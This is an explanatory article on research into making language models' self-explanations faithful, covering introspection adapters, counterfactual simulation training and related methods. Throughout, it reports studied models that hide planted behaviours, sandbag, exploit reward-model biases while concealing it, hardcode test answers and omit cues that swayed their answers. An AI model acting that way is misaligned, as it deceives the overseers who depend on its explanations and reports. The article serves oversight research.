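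Fine-tuning can change a model's general behaviour in ways its developer doesn't expect, and an explanation of one answer may not reveal this. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models to describe the behaviours they learned from fine-tuning. The researchers choose and instil these behaviours themselves, so they know the correct descriptions in advance.

The researchers started with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and instructed it to behave in a particular way, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. They collected its responses and fine-tuned a new version of the model to behave that way without the instruction. They made 682 such versions in eight categories.

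An *introspection adapter* is a small set of extra parameters that researchers can attach to any of these versions. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter across many versions at once:

loss = −average of log *P*(description of behaviour *i* | question, version *i* with the adapter)

With the same adapter attached, the tidal-pool version has to describe tidal pools and the fire-risk version has to describe fire risks. No fixed answer fits both, so the description has to depend on the parameters that changed when the behaviour was planted. A round of preference training then teaches the adapted models to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

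The researchers tested the adapters on models whose training differed from that of the 682 versions:

- *AuditBench* contains 56 models with hidden behaviours and training not to confess to them. An AI investigator found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. It had ten guesses per model.
- Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. With five guesses per model, the researchers detected the compliance 57.8% of the time, although the adapted models never mentioned the codes.
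- One model had learned to exploit dozens of biases in reward models and to conceal this. It disclosed 16 of 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never stated the aim behind them.
- Two models had learned to *sandbag*, meaning to perform worse than they could. They described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, against 15.8% for comparable models that did not sandbag. They did not identify the particular form that they had learned.

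These behaviours differ from the planted ones, so the adapter has learned more than a list of planted behaviours. But it has a high rate of false alarms, so its descriptions are better used as leads to investigate than as findings. When attached to a model without any of the planted behaviours, it tends to describe behaviours from its training data. Adding a category of harmless behaviours to that data lowered the average rate at which AuditBench models described their hidden behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter learned to expect harmless ones.

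One of the smallest possible adapters, attached to a single layer of Qwen3-14B, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the model already contains the information and needs only a little training to put it into words.

### Comparing the sources of labels

Planted behaviours are convenient labels, but they record what the researchers meant to teach, which a model may not have learned. Some of Shenoy and colleagues' models never showed the rare behaviour they were supposed to have, though excluding these models made little difference. A more serious limit is that the labels don't cover the side effects developers most need to discover, because nobody plants those.

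Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, measure side effects instead. They took 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and gave each one 1,523 safety prompts. An AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how far each response complied with a harmful request. If a model averaged 2.1 for cybercrime and the original model averaged 1.5, the researchers would label the fine-tuned model as riskier in that category. Adapters trained on these labels also worked on new models and new safety categories. The labels required about 324,000 responses from the fine-tuned models alone, and they cover only the 13 categories the researchers measured.

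*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes its training labels from the model's everyday behaviour. For some labels, the researchers sampled five responses to a prompt and had another model write questions and answers about what the responses showed. For others, they secretly instructed the model to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and asked about the trait afterwards. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer in a separate role, the *observer*, so that it could learn to be accurate without also having to please users. To limit changes in the model's ordinary answers, they kept training those answers back towards the originals.

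On five tests involving problems such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks, the observer scored a case with the problem higher than one without it 90.7% of the time on average. The figure was 86.4% for general training in honesty and 82.8% for an outside model that read the transcripts. The tests used only yes-or-no questions, so they don't show whether the observer's longer explanations were accurate.

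An AI investigator can also look for causes that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the investigator picks out unexpected behaviour in real conversations, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

| Source of labels | Main cost | Reliability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting each word (Doi and colleagues) | One extra run per word | Can miss words that work together | One word at a time |
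| Describing features (Li and colleagues) | Low if descriptions already exist | Many descriptions are vague or wrong | Features that researchers have extracted |
| Patching or removing a hint (Li and colleagues) | One extra run per question | Exact for the change tested | Only that change |
| Removing a cue and rewriting the reasoning (Turpin and colleagues) | Two runs and an edit | Influence measured, wording invented | Cues chosen in advance |
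| Planting behaviours (Shenoy and colleagues) | Hundreds of fine-tuned models | High if the behaviour took hold | Behaviours that researchers thought of |
| Measuring side effects (Yoshida and colleagues) | About 1,500 responses per model | Depends on the AI judge | Chosen safety categories |
| Sampling ordinary behaviour (*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*) | Five responses per prompt, plus question-writing | Good for what the model does, weaker for why | Broad |
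| Investigating real conversations (Karvonen and colleagues) | About $1–2 per investigation | High for measured outcomes, lower for written explanations | Broad, where an edit to the prompt can reveal the cause |

The most reliable labels describe the result of one specific change. They are also narrow, because finding that an answer changes when a hint is removed does not show what else the answer depended on. For a fuller explanation, a writer, usually another language model, has to interpret the results, and the interpretation can be wrong even when every measurement is right. Karvonen and colleagues therefore judge explanations against the measured outcomes rather than the investigator's written account. When they trained models on those written accounts, the models' explanations helped weak simulators predict the models' behaviour, but misled strong simulators with specific claims that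 were often false.

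## Rewarding explanations that reveal what influenced the answer

Researchers can have a model explain its own behaviour, test each explanation with an experiment, and reward those that pass, which makes similar explanations more likely. The test results, rather than another writer's account of the model's behaviour, then shape what it learns to disclose.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts use the simulator test as their reward. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, has five steps.

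The first step is to make pairs of related questions. In the simplest kind, the two questions are identical except that one contains a cue. The six training cues include a fake answer key, the opinion of a named Stanford professor, and a note beside one option reading "# correct answer, do not show to LLM". The cues point to a wrong answer 80% of the time, because an accurate model would often choose the right answer even without a cue. The cues changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test. In the other kind of pair, a language model writes a generic variation on the original question.

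Next, the model answers both questions in separate conversations. It answers the question with the cue once, but answers the original question in each generic pair 16 times, because good explanations are harder to get for those pairs.

In the third step, the simulator that reads the model's reasoning and the one that sees only its answer each predict the answer to the second question. The two results determine the reward:

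| Prediction with the reasoning | Prediction without the reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −5 |

In the temple-mound case, reasoning that mentioned deferring to the professor could earn the full 5 points, because a simulator given only the answer "Hohokam" would probably not predict the switch to "Mississippian".

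In the fourth step, if none of the model's responses to a question passes, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning using both questions and both answers. For cues, the copy also gets instructions. If the cue changed the answer, the rewrite must first argue for the answer the model gave without the cue, then say that it is changing its answer because of the cue. If the cue made no difference, the rewrite must say so. The simulator tests each rewrite, and the copy gets up to ten attempts. Nearly all the rewrites for cues eventually pass, compared with about 70–80% for generic pairs.

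Finally, the model trains on the good and bad responses by reducing this loss:

loss = −*w*₁ × log *P*(good response) − λ × *w*₂ × log(1 − *P*(bad response) + ε)

*P* is the probability that the model assigns to a response, including the reasoning and the answer. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the absolute values of the two rewards. The first term falls as the good response becomes more likely, and the second falls as the bad response becomes less likely. Hase and Potts set λ, which controls how much the bad responses count, to 0.4. The tiny number ε prevents the formula from taking the logarithm of zero.

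Suppose both weights are 5 and both probabilities are 0.5. (A whole paragraph's probability is far lower, but these numbers are easier to follow.) The good response adds 3.47 to the loss and the bad one adds 1.39. If training raises the good response's probability to 0.9 and lowers the bad one's to 0.1, they add only 0.53 and 0.21.

The model then answers the questions again, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds. Each round also includes some of the questions without cues, paired with the model's own responses, to keep those answers stable.

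Reasoning can earn the reward of 5 only when the simulator fails without the reasoning, which usually means that the cue changed the answer. Training reinforces the answer together with the reasoning, so a large reward for admitting deference also encourages the model to defer. Hase and Potts found that a value of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, while higher values could increase it. A lower value could reduce the influence of cues and still improve the simulator's predictions.

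### Results with cues and with generic questions

One physics question is about how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A note in the prompt marks "four times as much" as the correct answer. Before the training, gpt-oss-120b simply stated that this option was correct. After the training, it worked out that the force would only double, remarked that the note seemed wrong, and chose the marked option because of the note. A reader can tell from the second response what the model would have answered without the note.

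Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b on four datasets: SNLI (where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another), two sets of ethical questions, and one set of legal questions. With cues, the simulator's G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. The simulator that didn't see the reasoning scored about the same as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning, not from more predictable answers.

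On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. If a cue changed 100 answers, the simulator would now detect its influence in 87 of them instead of 12. These figures imply that G-mean rose by at least 57 points, which is above the range Hase and Potts give, so the recall and false-alarm figures may come from a different run. The gain is large by either measure, and accuracy on the questions themselves usually fell by only one or two points.

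The method worked much less well with cues that argue against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on four such cues and tested it on the same four. G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that recommend an option. The model learned its training examples perfectly but did not apply the pattern to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect the cause is negation, which earlier language models also handled badly.

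Generic questions are a broader test, because the second question can differ from the first in many ways. In one SNLI question, a man with a backpack is looking at white objects on the ground, and the model has to judge whether it follows that he is hiking. The model answered no, reasoning that he might be on a street. The second question put him on a mountain trail, which removes that objection, but the model still answered no. After the training, its reasoning on the first question was that he could just be standing there. That reason applies to both questions, and the simulator predicted the second answer correctly.

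On generic questions, simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not all of this came from better explanations. The simulator that read the reasoning increased its lead over the one that saw only the answers from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI, and from 1.5 to 3 on one of the ethics datasets. On the other ethics dataset and the legal questions, the gain came from the answers, since the simulator that saw only those improved too. These were the only two of the eight comparisons (four datasets, each with cues and with generic questions) in which the reasoning was not responsible for the gain.

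Changed answers can raise the score because the simulator has to predict what the model will do, and training can make the model more consistent. Suppose a model says it is acceptable to eat someone's last doughnut but wrong to eat their last biscuit. If training leads it to call both wrong, anyone who knows the first answer can guess the second, even if the reasoning is no better. The way Hase and Potts selected the generic questions may add to this effect. They kept questions on which the model's answer differed from the simulator's own, so when one of these answers changed, it would often have moved towards what the simulator expected.

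Another experiment suggests why generic questions are difficult. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the first question to the second, so the model had to explain how it would react to a cue it had not yet seen. The trained model guessed what the cue would be. It might describe how it would treat a note marking the correct answer when the second question actually contained a professor's opinion, and that explanation did not help the simulator. A model can disclose the effect of a cue it has seen, but it cannot describe in a few sentences how it would respond to every possible change.

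### Rewriting compared with reinforcement learning

The rewriting step is not essential. Hase and Potts also tried reinforcement learning alone. gpt-oss-120b wrote eight responses to each MMLU question with a cue and learned from those the simulator scored well.

| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| Average length of reasoning (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

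Reinforcement learning alone can only strengthen disclosures that the model already writes. If all eight responses leave out the professor, the model has no good example to learn from, whereas a rewrite can supply one immediately. According to Hase and Potts, responses grew longer because longer ones were more likely to mention the cue, so rewarding those that passed also rewarded length. Rewriting also did better on new cues.

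Hase and Potts made this comparison with the simulator that suited reinforcement learning best. With most other simulators, including their usual one, reinforcement learning did much worse. But the advantage of rewriting depends on how often rewrites succeed, and they often fail for generic questions. For those questions, the method therefore combines rewriting with 16 responses per question.

Rewriting also gives the model a fixed pattern for its explanations. The copy that writes the new reasoning is given the model's answer without the cue, and its instructions specify the order of the argument and the admission. As with verbalization fine-tuning, the experiment establishes that the cue had an influence, but the words that describe it are invented. The trained model's admission can therefore identify the right cause without accurately describing the steps that led to the answer. The model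 must still determine when to admit an influence, since it must also say when a cue made no difference. The low false-alarm rate on SNLI is evidence that it can do this.

### Rewarding mentions that match influence

Cheah and colleagues use a simpler reward that needs no simulator, because it depends only on whether mention matches influence:

| | Explanation mentions the change | Explanation leaves it out |
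|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 1 | 0 |
| Answer stayed the same | 0 | 1 |

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B separately on two kinds of change. One was a randomly chosen word, such as "secretly" in the example about Jordan staying late at the office. The other was an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, attributed to the user, a teacher, a friend or someone else. Half the training examples contained a change that had altered the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the change would earn an average reward of 0.5.

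The models answer first and explain afterwards. For each question, the model writes 16 explanations of the answer it has already given, and software searches each one for the inserted word or opinion. A reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares the 16 rewards with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

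Training makes explanations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose "secretly" changed the answer and 4 of the 16 explanations mention it. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the explanations that mention the word each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If none of the 16 mentioned it, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question. The same weakness slowed reinforcement learning in the experiments by Hase and Potts.

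The table shows Phi-CCT scores on held-out questions from the same two datasets as the training questions.

| | Inserted words, before → after | Opinions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.048 → 0.536 | 0.038 → 0.664 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.058 → 0.607 |

If half the changes influence the answer and the two kinds of error are equally common, a Phi of 0.664 means that the model correctly mentions or omits a change in about 83% of cases, and 0.404 means about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore learned a lot about when to mention an opinion, but Qwen3-8B was still wrong about inserted words in roughly three cases out of ten. Training on one kind of change helped only a little with the other. The training also relied on records of what influenced the model's answers before training began, which may no longer be accurate for the trained model.

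#### Detecting an influence without disclosing it

A model's explanation could leave out an influence because the model cannot detect it or has not learned to report it. To distinguish these possibilities, Cheah and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of the models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a particular change had altered their answer. Li and colleagues used the same kind of supervised training for hints.

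The models became much better at this. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation between its replies and the true influence rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for inserted words, and from about zero to 0.592 for opinions. (The paper's text and tables give different scores for Llama.) But when Cheah and colleagues asked the same fine-tuned models to explain their answers, the explanations usually left out the influences that the models could now detect. The models often gave generic explanations instead, for example that the word had not affected the decision.

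This makes sense because a question such as "Did 'secretly' change your answer?" gives the model the word to judge. To write an explanation, the model has to find that word in the whole prompt on its own. The supervised training rewarded only the one-word reply, so it didn't encourage the model to use the same information elsewhere. Reinforcement learning on explanations, however, modestly improved the models' yes-or-no replies.

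"Detection" may be too strong a word for what the models learned, because a model could do well by learning which sorts of words usually change its answers, without any access to what influenced a particular answer. The result still matters in practice, because a good score on direct questions about influence is not evidence that a model's ordinary explanations will mention that influence.

#### Checks for short answers and copied prompts

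Cheah and colleagues checked for two shortcuts that are subtler than always or never mentioning the change. The model could write very short explanations, which leave little room for a false alarm, or it could copy large parts of the prompt, which would include the inserted word. They measured copying as the number of different words that appear in both the explanation and the prompt, divided by the length of the explanation.

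Explanations became shorter, especially when they left out the inserted word. Cheah and colleagues call this "risk-averse". The shortening might remove only padding, or it might also remove context that a reader needs. The researchers found no significant increase in copying when the model correctly mentioned the change, so copying does not explain the better scores.

Neither check considers what the explanation says about the word. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and "cut to the chase", and the model has to choose what Remy will want to do next. It chose "give directions in an organized fashion". When the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" before "organized", it switched to making sure the directions were accurate. One of the trained models explained this choice by writing that Remy would *not* worry about whether the directions were accurate or organised in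 a "tutorially" fashion. The explanation earned the full reward because it contained the word, even though it contradicted the model's own answer and didn't mention that the word had changed that answer.

Other explanations are better. Inserting the word "smilingly" changed Qwen3-8B's answer from "yes" to "maybe" on whether one sentence followed from another. One trained version's explanation was that the word added something the first sentence did not confirm. This explanation and the previous one count equally towards Phi-CCT.

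### Giving the judge evidence of influence

Chua and Evans found indirect evidence that reward models, which judge responses in preference training, favour responses that don't mention a cue. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested this in *Truthful or Fabricated?* with two publicly available reward models, using prompts that contained a useful cue and an instruction not to use it.

In one set-up, called Math Book, Llama-3.1-8B had to solve an algebra problem. The prompt also contained some worked solutions, including the solution to that problem, and an instruction not to look at them. In the other, BiasQA, the model had to choose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a particular profession, without relying on stereotypes.

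The model used the solutions anyway. Its accuracy on the algebra problems was 18.1 percentage points higher with the relevant solution than with an unrelated one. But the share of responses that mentioned using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points.

The reward models made the model even less likely to admit that it had broken the instruction. When Ferreira and colleagues had the model write 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that the larger reward model scored highest, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model gave higher scores to correct answers and lower scores to admissions. A correct answer with a made-up derivation therefore scored well on both counts, and the reward model could not detect that the derivation was made up.

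Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model information about whether the cue had changed the answer. They asked the model each question again without the cue. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response before the reward model scored it. For the algebra problems, the sentence was "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." They call this a causal attribution, though it covers only one cue rather than scoring every part of the input. The reward model needed no retraining.

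They then used the scores for preference training. The model wrote ten responses to each question and was trained to favour the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. One version added the sentence whenever the two answers differed. A stricter version added it only when the original answer was also the one the cue favoured. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations with the larger reward model. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model chose the answer the cue favoured, would not have chosen it without the cue, and did not admit using the cue.

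| | Algebra, one response | Algebra, majority of 16 | Pronouns, one response | Pronouns, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary preference training | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Sentence added if the answer changed | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Sentence added under the stricter rule | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

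Across both reward models, the added sentence reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary preference training. The benefit was large for pronouns but small for algebra, and with majority voting, unfaithful algebra explanations remained more common than before preference training. The weaker algebra results may be because the reward model gives more weight to correctness. It scored correct answers above wrong ones even when the response disclosed using the solutions, so the added sentence probably didn't lower the score enough to change which response scored highest.

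Harm from ordinary preference training also depended on the judge. With the smaller reward model, it did not increase unfaithful explanations of pronoun choices.

These results are not directly comparable to those of Hase and Potts, because the added sentence lowers the score of a response that used the cue whether or not the explanation admits it. The model can therefore become less unfaithful by relying less on the cue or by disclosing it more, and both seem to have happened. For pronouns, the profession shifted the model towards stereotypical answers by 7 to 8 points less than it did after ordinary preference training, and admissions usually became more common. A developer who has told a model not to use a cue would presumably welcome both changes, but someone has to know in advance which cue matters and write a suitable sentence about it.

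### Leaving the parameters alone

This training would be unnecessary if a model could give accurate explanations when asked. Hase and Potts tried four prompts on Qwen3-235B-A22B. One asked for exhaustive reasoning and another for general principles. A third quoted Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness and told the model not to omit anything that affected its answer. The fourth described the simulator test and said that the reasoning should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

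The instruction describing the test worked best, raising G-mean by 11 points, so the model could already report some influences without training. Counterfactual Simulation Training raised it by 36 points. Such instructions hardly affect the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, so Hase and Potts increased its "reasoning effort" setting instead, which made almost no difference. Training outperformed the best setting by 35 points.

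Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, argue for a different way of avoiding training, which is to change the question. Training requires access to a model's parameters and can be expensive. They illustrate the problem of unfaithful explanations with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills and age, but never gender.

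The method, which they call a *removal wrapper*, works in four steps:

1. A second language model lists the pieces of information in the question, such as age, gender and skills.
2. The first model answers and explains itself, and the second identifies which pieces the explanation credits.
3. The second model rewrites the question without the uncredited pieces.
4. The first model answers the new question in a fresh conversation, and the user sees only this response.

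Gender can't influence the second answer if it no longer appears in the question. The method therefore changes the answer to fit the explanation, unlike the methods of Hase and Potts and of Cheah and colleagues, which change the explanation instead.

Luo and colleagues tested this method on factual questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. They measured the correlation between how much each piece of information affected the answers and how often the model credited it in its explanations. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87. Telling the model to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48. The results for Gemma-4-12B were similar.

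Part of this improvement is built into the method, because deleting an unmentioned hint brings both its influence and its mentions to zero. A more independent test measures how well a simulator predicts the model's answers to related questions. Before the change, Qwen3.5-9B's explanations made the simulator slightly less accurate. Afterwards, they closed 21% of the gap between its accuracy without explanations and perfect accuracy. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 47%.

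The wrapper needs several extra model runs for every question, and it depends on the second model identifying and removing the right information. If the explanation omits something relevant, such as a candidate's nursing qualification, the wrapper can delete that too, so it has no effect on the second answer. The method is best suited to information that should be irrelevant, such as gender in hiring. Even then, it removes the influence from the answer without reporting it, so an employer would have to compare the two answers to discover that the model had favoured women.

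## Making the written reasoning determine the answer

The removal wrapper makes an answer match its explanation by running the model on the question again. Researchers can also train a model so that its answer follows from its chain of thought the first time.

### FRODO

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured how much language models' answers depend on the written reasoning. One of their questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. Sound reasoning notes that one is a god of the sea and the other of fire, so the answer is no. If the question named Neptune instead, the reasoning would note that both are sea gods, and the answer would be yes. The researchers kept the question about Vulcan but gave the model the reasoning about Neptune. A model that relies on the reasoning should now answer yes. Over many questions, they calculated:

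indirect effect = accuracy with the original reasoning − accuracy with the altered reasoning

GPT-4 changed its answer only about 30% of the time when it received altered reasoning.

Their training method, FRODO, divides the work between two small models. The *inference module* writes the reasoning. It learns from pairs in which a larger language model has written sound reasoning and *counterfactual* reasoning, which leads to a different answer. The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model:

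loss = −log σ(score of sound reasoning − score of counterfactual reasoning)

The score of a piece of reasoning rises as training makes that reasoning more likely, and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the sound reasoning scores 2 points higher.

The *reasoning module* reads the question and the reasoning, then answers. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

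1. −log *P*(correct answer | question, sound reasoning)
2. −log *P*(other answer | question, counterfactual reasoning)
3. max(0, 1 − (score of the correct answer after sound reasoning − its score after counterfactual reasoning))

(The paper prints the third term with the opposite sign, but its description matches this version.) The second term matters most for making the answer depend on the reasoning. It gives the same question two target answers, so a module that ignored the reasoning would get one of them wrong.

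With a 3-billion-parameter model, the indirect effect on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning and 39.9 after FRODO. Without the second term, FRODO reached only 34.6. On QuaRel, which asks about everyday physics, FRODO's gain was only 2 points. FRODO also made a 770-million-parameter model about 5 points more accurate on each of four datasets.

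Making the answer depend more on the written reasoning isn't always an improvement, because the second term trains the module to follow bad reasoning to a wrong answer. On maths problems, the indirect effect was 21 points for GPT-4 and 56 for ChatGPT. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often rejected the altered steps and worked out the correct ones, which is what a user would want but lowered its indirect effect.

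### FRIT

Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025), in *FRIT*, test whether a model's answer depends on each step of its reasoning. They replace one step with an unrelated fact in the same writing style, let the model continue, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, they label the step causally important and keep it. If not, they delete that step and everything after it, then have the model rewrite the deleted part until it reaches the original answer again. Every step in the final chain of thought has passed this test.

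This becomes the preferred half of a training pair. The other half is the model's first attempt with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact. Both halves end in the same answer, and the researchers train the model on the pairs with DPO. Training can change which steps matter, so they make new pairs at the start of each of three rounds, with 480 questions per round.

The table shows the share of steps that changed the answer, before and after training.

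| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 63.2% → 66.6% | 32.9% → 33.6% |
| SVAMP (simpler arithmetic problems) | 43.9% → 45.4% | 26.9% → 27.3% |
| StrategyQA | 83.9% → 84.7% | 39.6% → 41.1% |

Only Mistral's gain on GSM8K is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The standard errors for Qwen run from 2.4 to 5.0 points, well above any of its gains. Accuracy improved more, with Mistral's rising from 35.0% to 42.6% on GSM8K.

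The choice of pairs may be one reason the effects are small. A model can learn to prefer the better example in each pair by keeping irrelevant facts out of its reasoning, whether or not its answer depends on the reasoning that remains. The test also counts any change of answer, even a random one, as an effect of the replaced step. Mistral's highest score was on StrategyQA, where it answered only 27.4% of the questions correctly before training, so some of its apparent dependence on its reasoning may have been instability in its answers.

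A later version of the paper renames the method LIFT and measures how much replacing a step lowers the log-probability of the answer. One question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic dance music, at a funeral. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote four steps, and replacing any of them left the probability of its answer unchanged. After training, it wrote three steps with much the same content, but replacing any one made the answer about 20 times less likely, a difference a reader could not have detected from the text.

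LIFT also shows that training a model to depend on its written reasoning can reduce its accuracy. When Qwen3-8B was trained for dependence alone, its dependence score on GSM8K reached 3.138, but its accuracy was 39.2%. When the training also gave full weight to correct answers, the dependence score was 1.330 and accuracy was 86.7%.

### Controlling what the answer can draw on

More recent methods work on *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier words when it processes a word, giving some of them more weight than others.

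In *AtManRL*, Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026) use attention to score reasoning for reinforcement learning. After the model writes a response, they turn down the attention to every word of its reasoning, then adjust these settings over 200 small steps until the correct answer becomes likely again. The idea is that the more attention they have to restore, the more the answer needed the reasoning, and the higher the reward. However, the printed formula seems to do the opposite, giving the higher reward to words that stay turned down. Correct answers earn a separate reward.

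Höth and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained this way with a copy trained only on correct answers. On GSM8K, its chain of thought averaged 104 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 187 for the copy, and numbers made up 16.8% of it instead of 11.4%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts was almost the same, at 89.6% against 90.0%. The researchers have not yet tested whether the shorter reasoning is more faithful. They say that influence on the answer is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and they warn that the reward may discourage useful remarks such as "Wait, let me rethink".

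An answer can draw heavily on the reasoning and still draw on the question as well. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, point out that FRODO leaves this direct route open, because its reasoning module can still read the question. They call a model faithful if the question affects the answer only through the reasoning:

*P*(answer | question, reasoning) = *P*(answer | reasoning)

To move a model towards this condition, they fine-tune it on ordinary examples and three altered kinds:

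| Question | Reasoning | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Argues for a different answer | The different answer |
| Contains a misleading cue | Original | Original |
| Missing | Original | Original |

On the altered examples, the model is trained only to produce the answer, not to write the misleading reasoning. When the trained model is in use, software also prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question.

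Across three models and four datasets, CASE scored 37% higher on average than the strongest competing method in each setting. Part of this gain comes from the similarity between the tests and the training, because two of the measures swap the reasoning or the question much as the training does. The block is also incomplete because the model can attend to the question while it writes the reasoning, so the activations for the reasoning can carry information that is missing from its words. Wang and colleagues count this information as part of the reasoning, but a person reading the text would not see it.

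*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) changes how reinforcement learning updates the model's parameters, but not how responses are generated or rewarded. In CoT Gradient, the most successful of its four variants, only the computation at the positions of the reasoning tokens contributes directly to the update. This is meant to train the model to reach its answer through the written reasoning rather than directly from the question.

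The first test used arithmetic problems that included a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a small Gemma model increasingly copied the professor's wrong guesses, and the guessed number seldom appeared in its reasoning. All four variants made the number appear in the reasoning much more often. CoT Gradient also led the model to solve more of the problems where the guess was wrong.

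In another experiment, the model had to repair faulty code and could cheat by writing a table of the answers to the visible tests. Every version of the training led to cheating. The table almost never appeared in the model's reasoning after ordinary training, but it appeared far more often after training with three of the variants.

The effect also extended to hints not included in training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems and then added wrong hints. The model followed the hints about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary reinforcement learning, but after CoT Gradient its reasoning reflected the hint, at least implicitly, in about 90% of those cases. Reflecting a hint is a weaker standard than disclosing it. In the arithmetic test, reasoning that contained the professor's number counted as mentioning the hint even if it never referred to the professor.

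### When a cue decides what the model writes

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists two separate requirements for faithful reasoning: it must cause the answer, and it must disclose all of the answer's critical causes. A model can meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

Suppose a model advises a user on which of two flats to rent. Flat A is cheaper and flat B is closer to work. The model recommends A whenever it writes about the rent and B whenever it writes about the commute. It normally writes about the commute 20% of the time. When the user adds that a friend prefers B, this rises to 90%, but the model never mentions the friend.

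The friend's opinion has raised recommendations of B from 20% to 90%, yet the recommendation depends entirely on the written reasoning. The model would switch to A if researchers replaced the argument about the journey with one about the rent, but its recommendation would stay the same if they deleted the friend's opinion after the model had written its reasoning. The model would do well on corruption tests and fully meet Wang and colleagues' condition, but the user would not learn that the friend's opinion had determined which argument the model made.

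Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can depend on reasoning that omits important information from the prompt. They therefore add a measure of completeness, based on how much the prompt still helps predict the answer once the reasoning is known. In the flat example, the prompt adds nothing further, so even this measure would give a perfect score. It misses cues that affect the answer by shaping the reasoning, because it detects only those that bypass the reasoning.

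Their results also show that one model can disclose what influenced its answers more often than another, yet depend less on its written reasoning. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so only 54.3% of the time. But blocking access to the reasoning changed Qwen's answer probabilities less than DeepSeek's, so Qwen was less faithful by that measure of dependence.

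### Bias-augmented consistency training

If a cue should have no influence, researchers can train the model to reason as if the cue were absent, so its explanation has less to disclose. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about oil spills. GPT-3.5 normally reasoned that a spill reduces the nutrients available to plants, and chose option A. When the prompt favoured option B, the model argued that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. The researchers paired the prompt favouring B with the reasoning the model had written without the cue, and fine-tuned the model on many such pairs. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the model supplies the reasoning itself.

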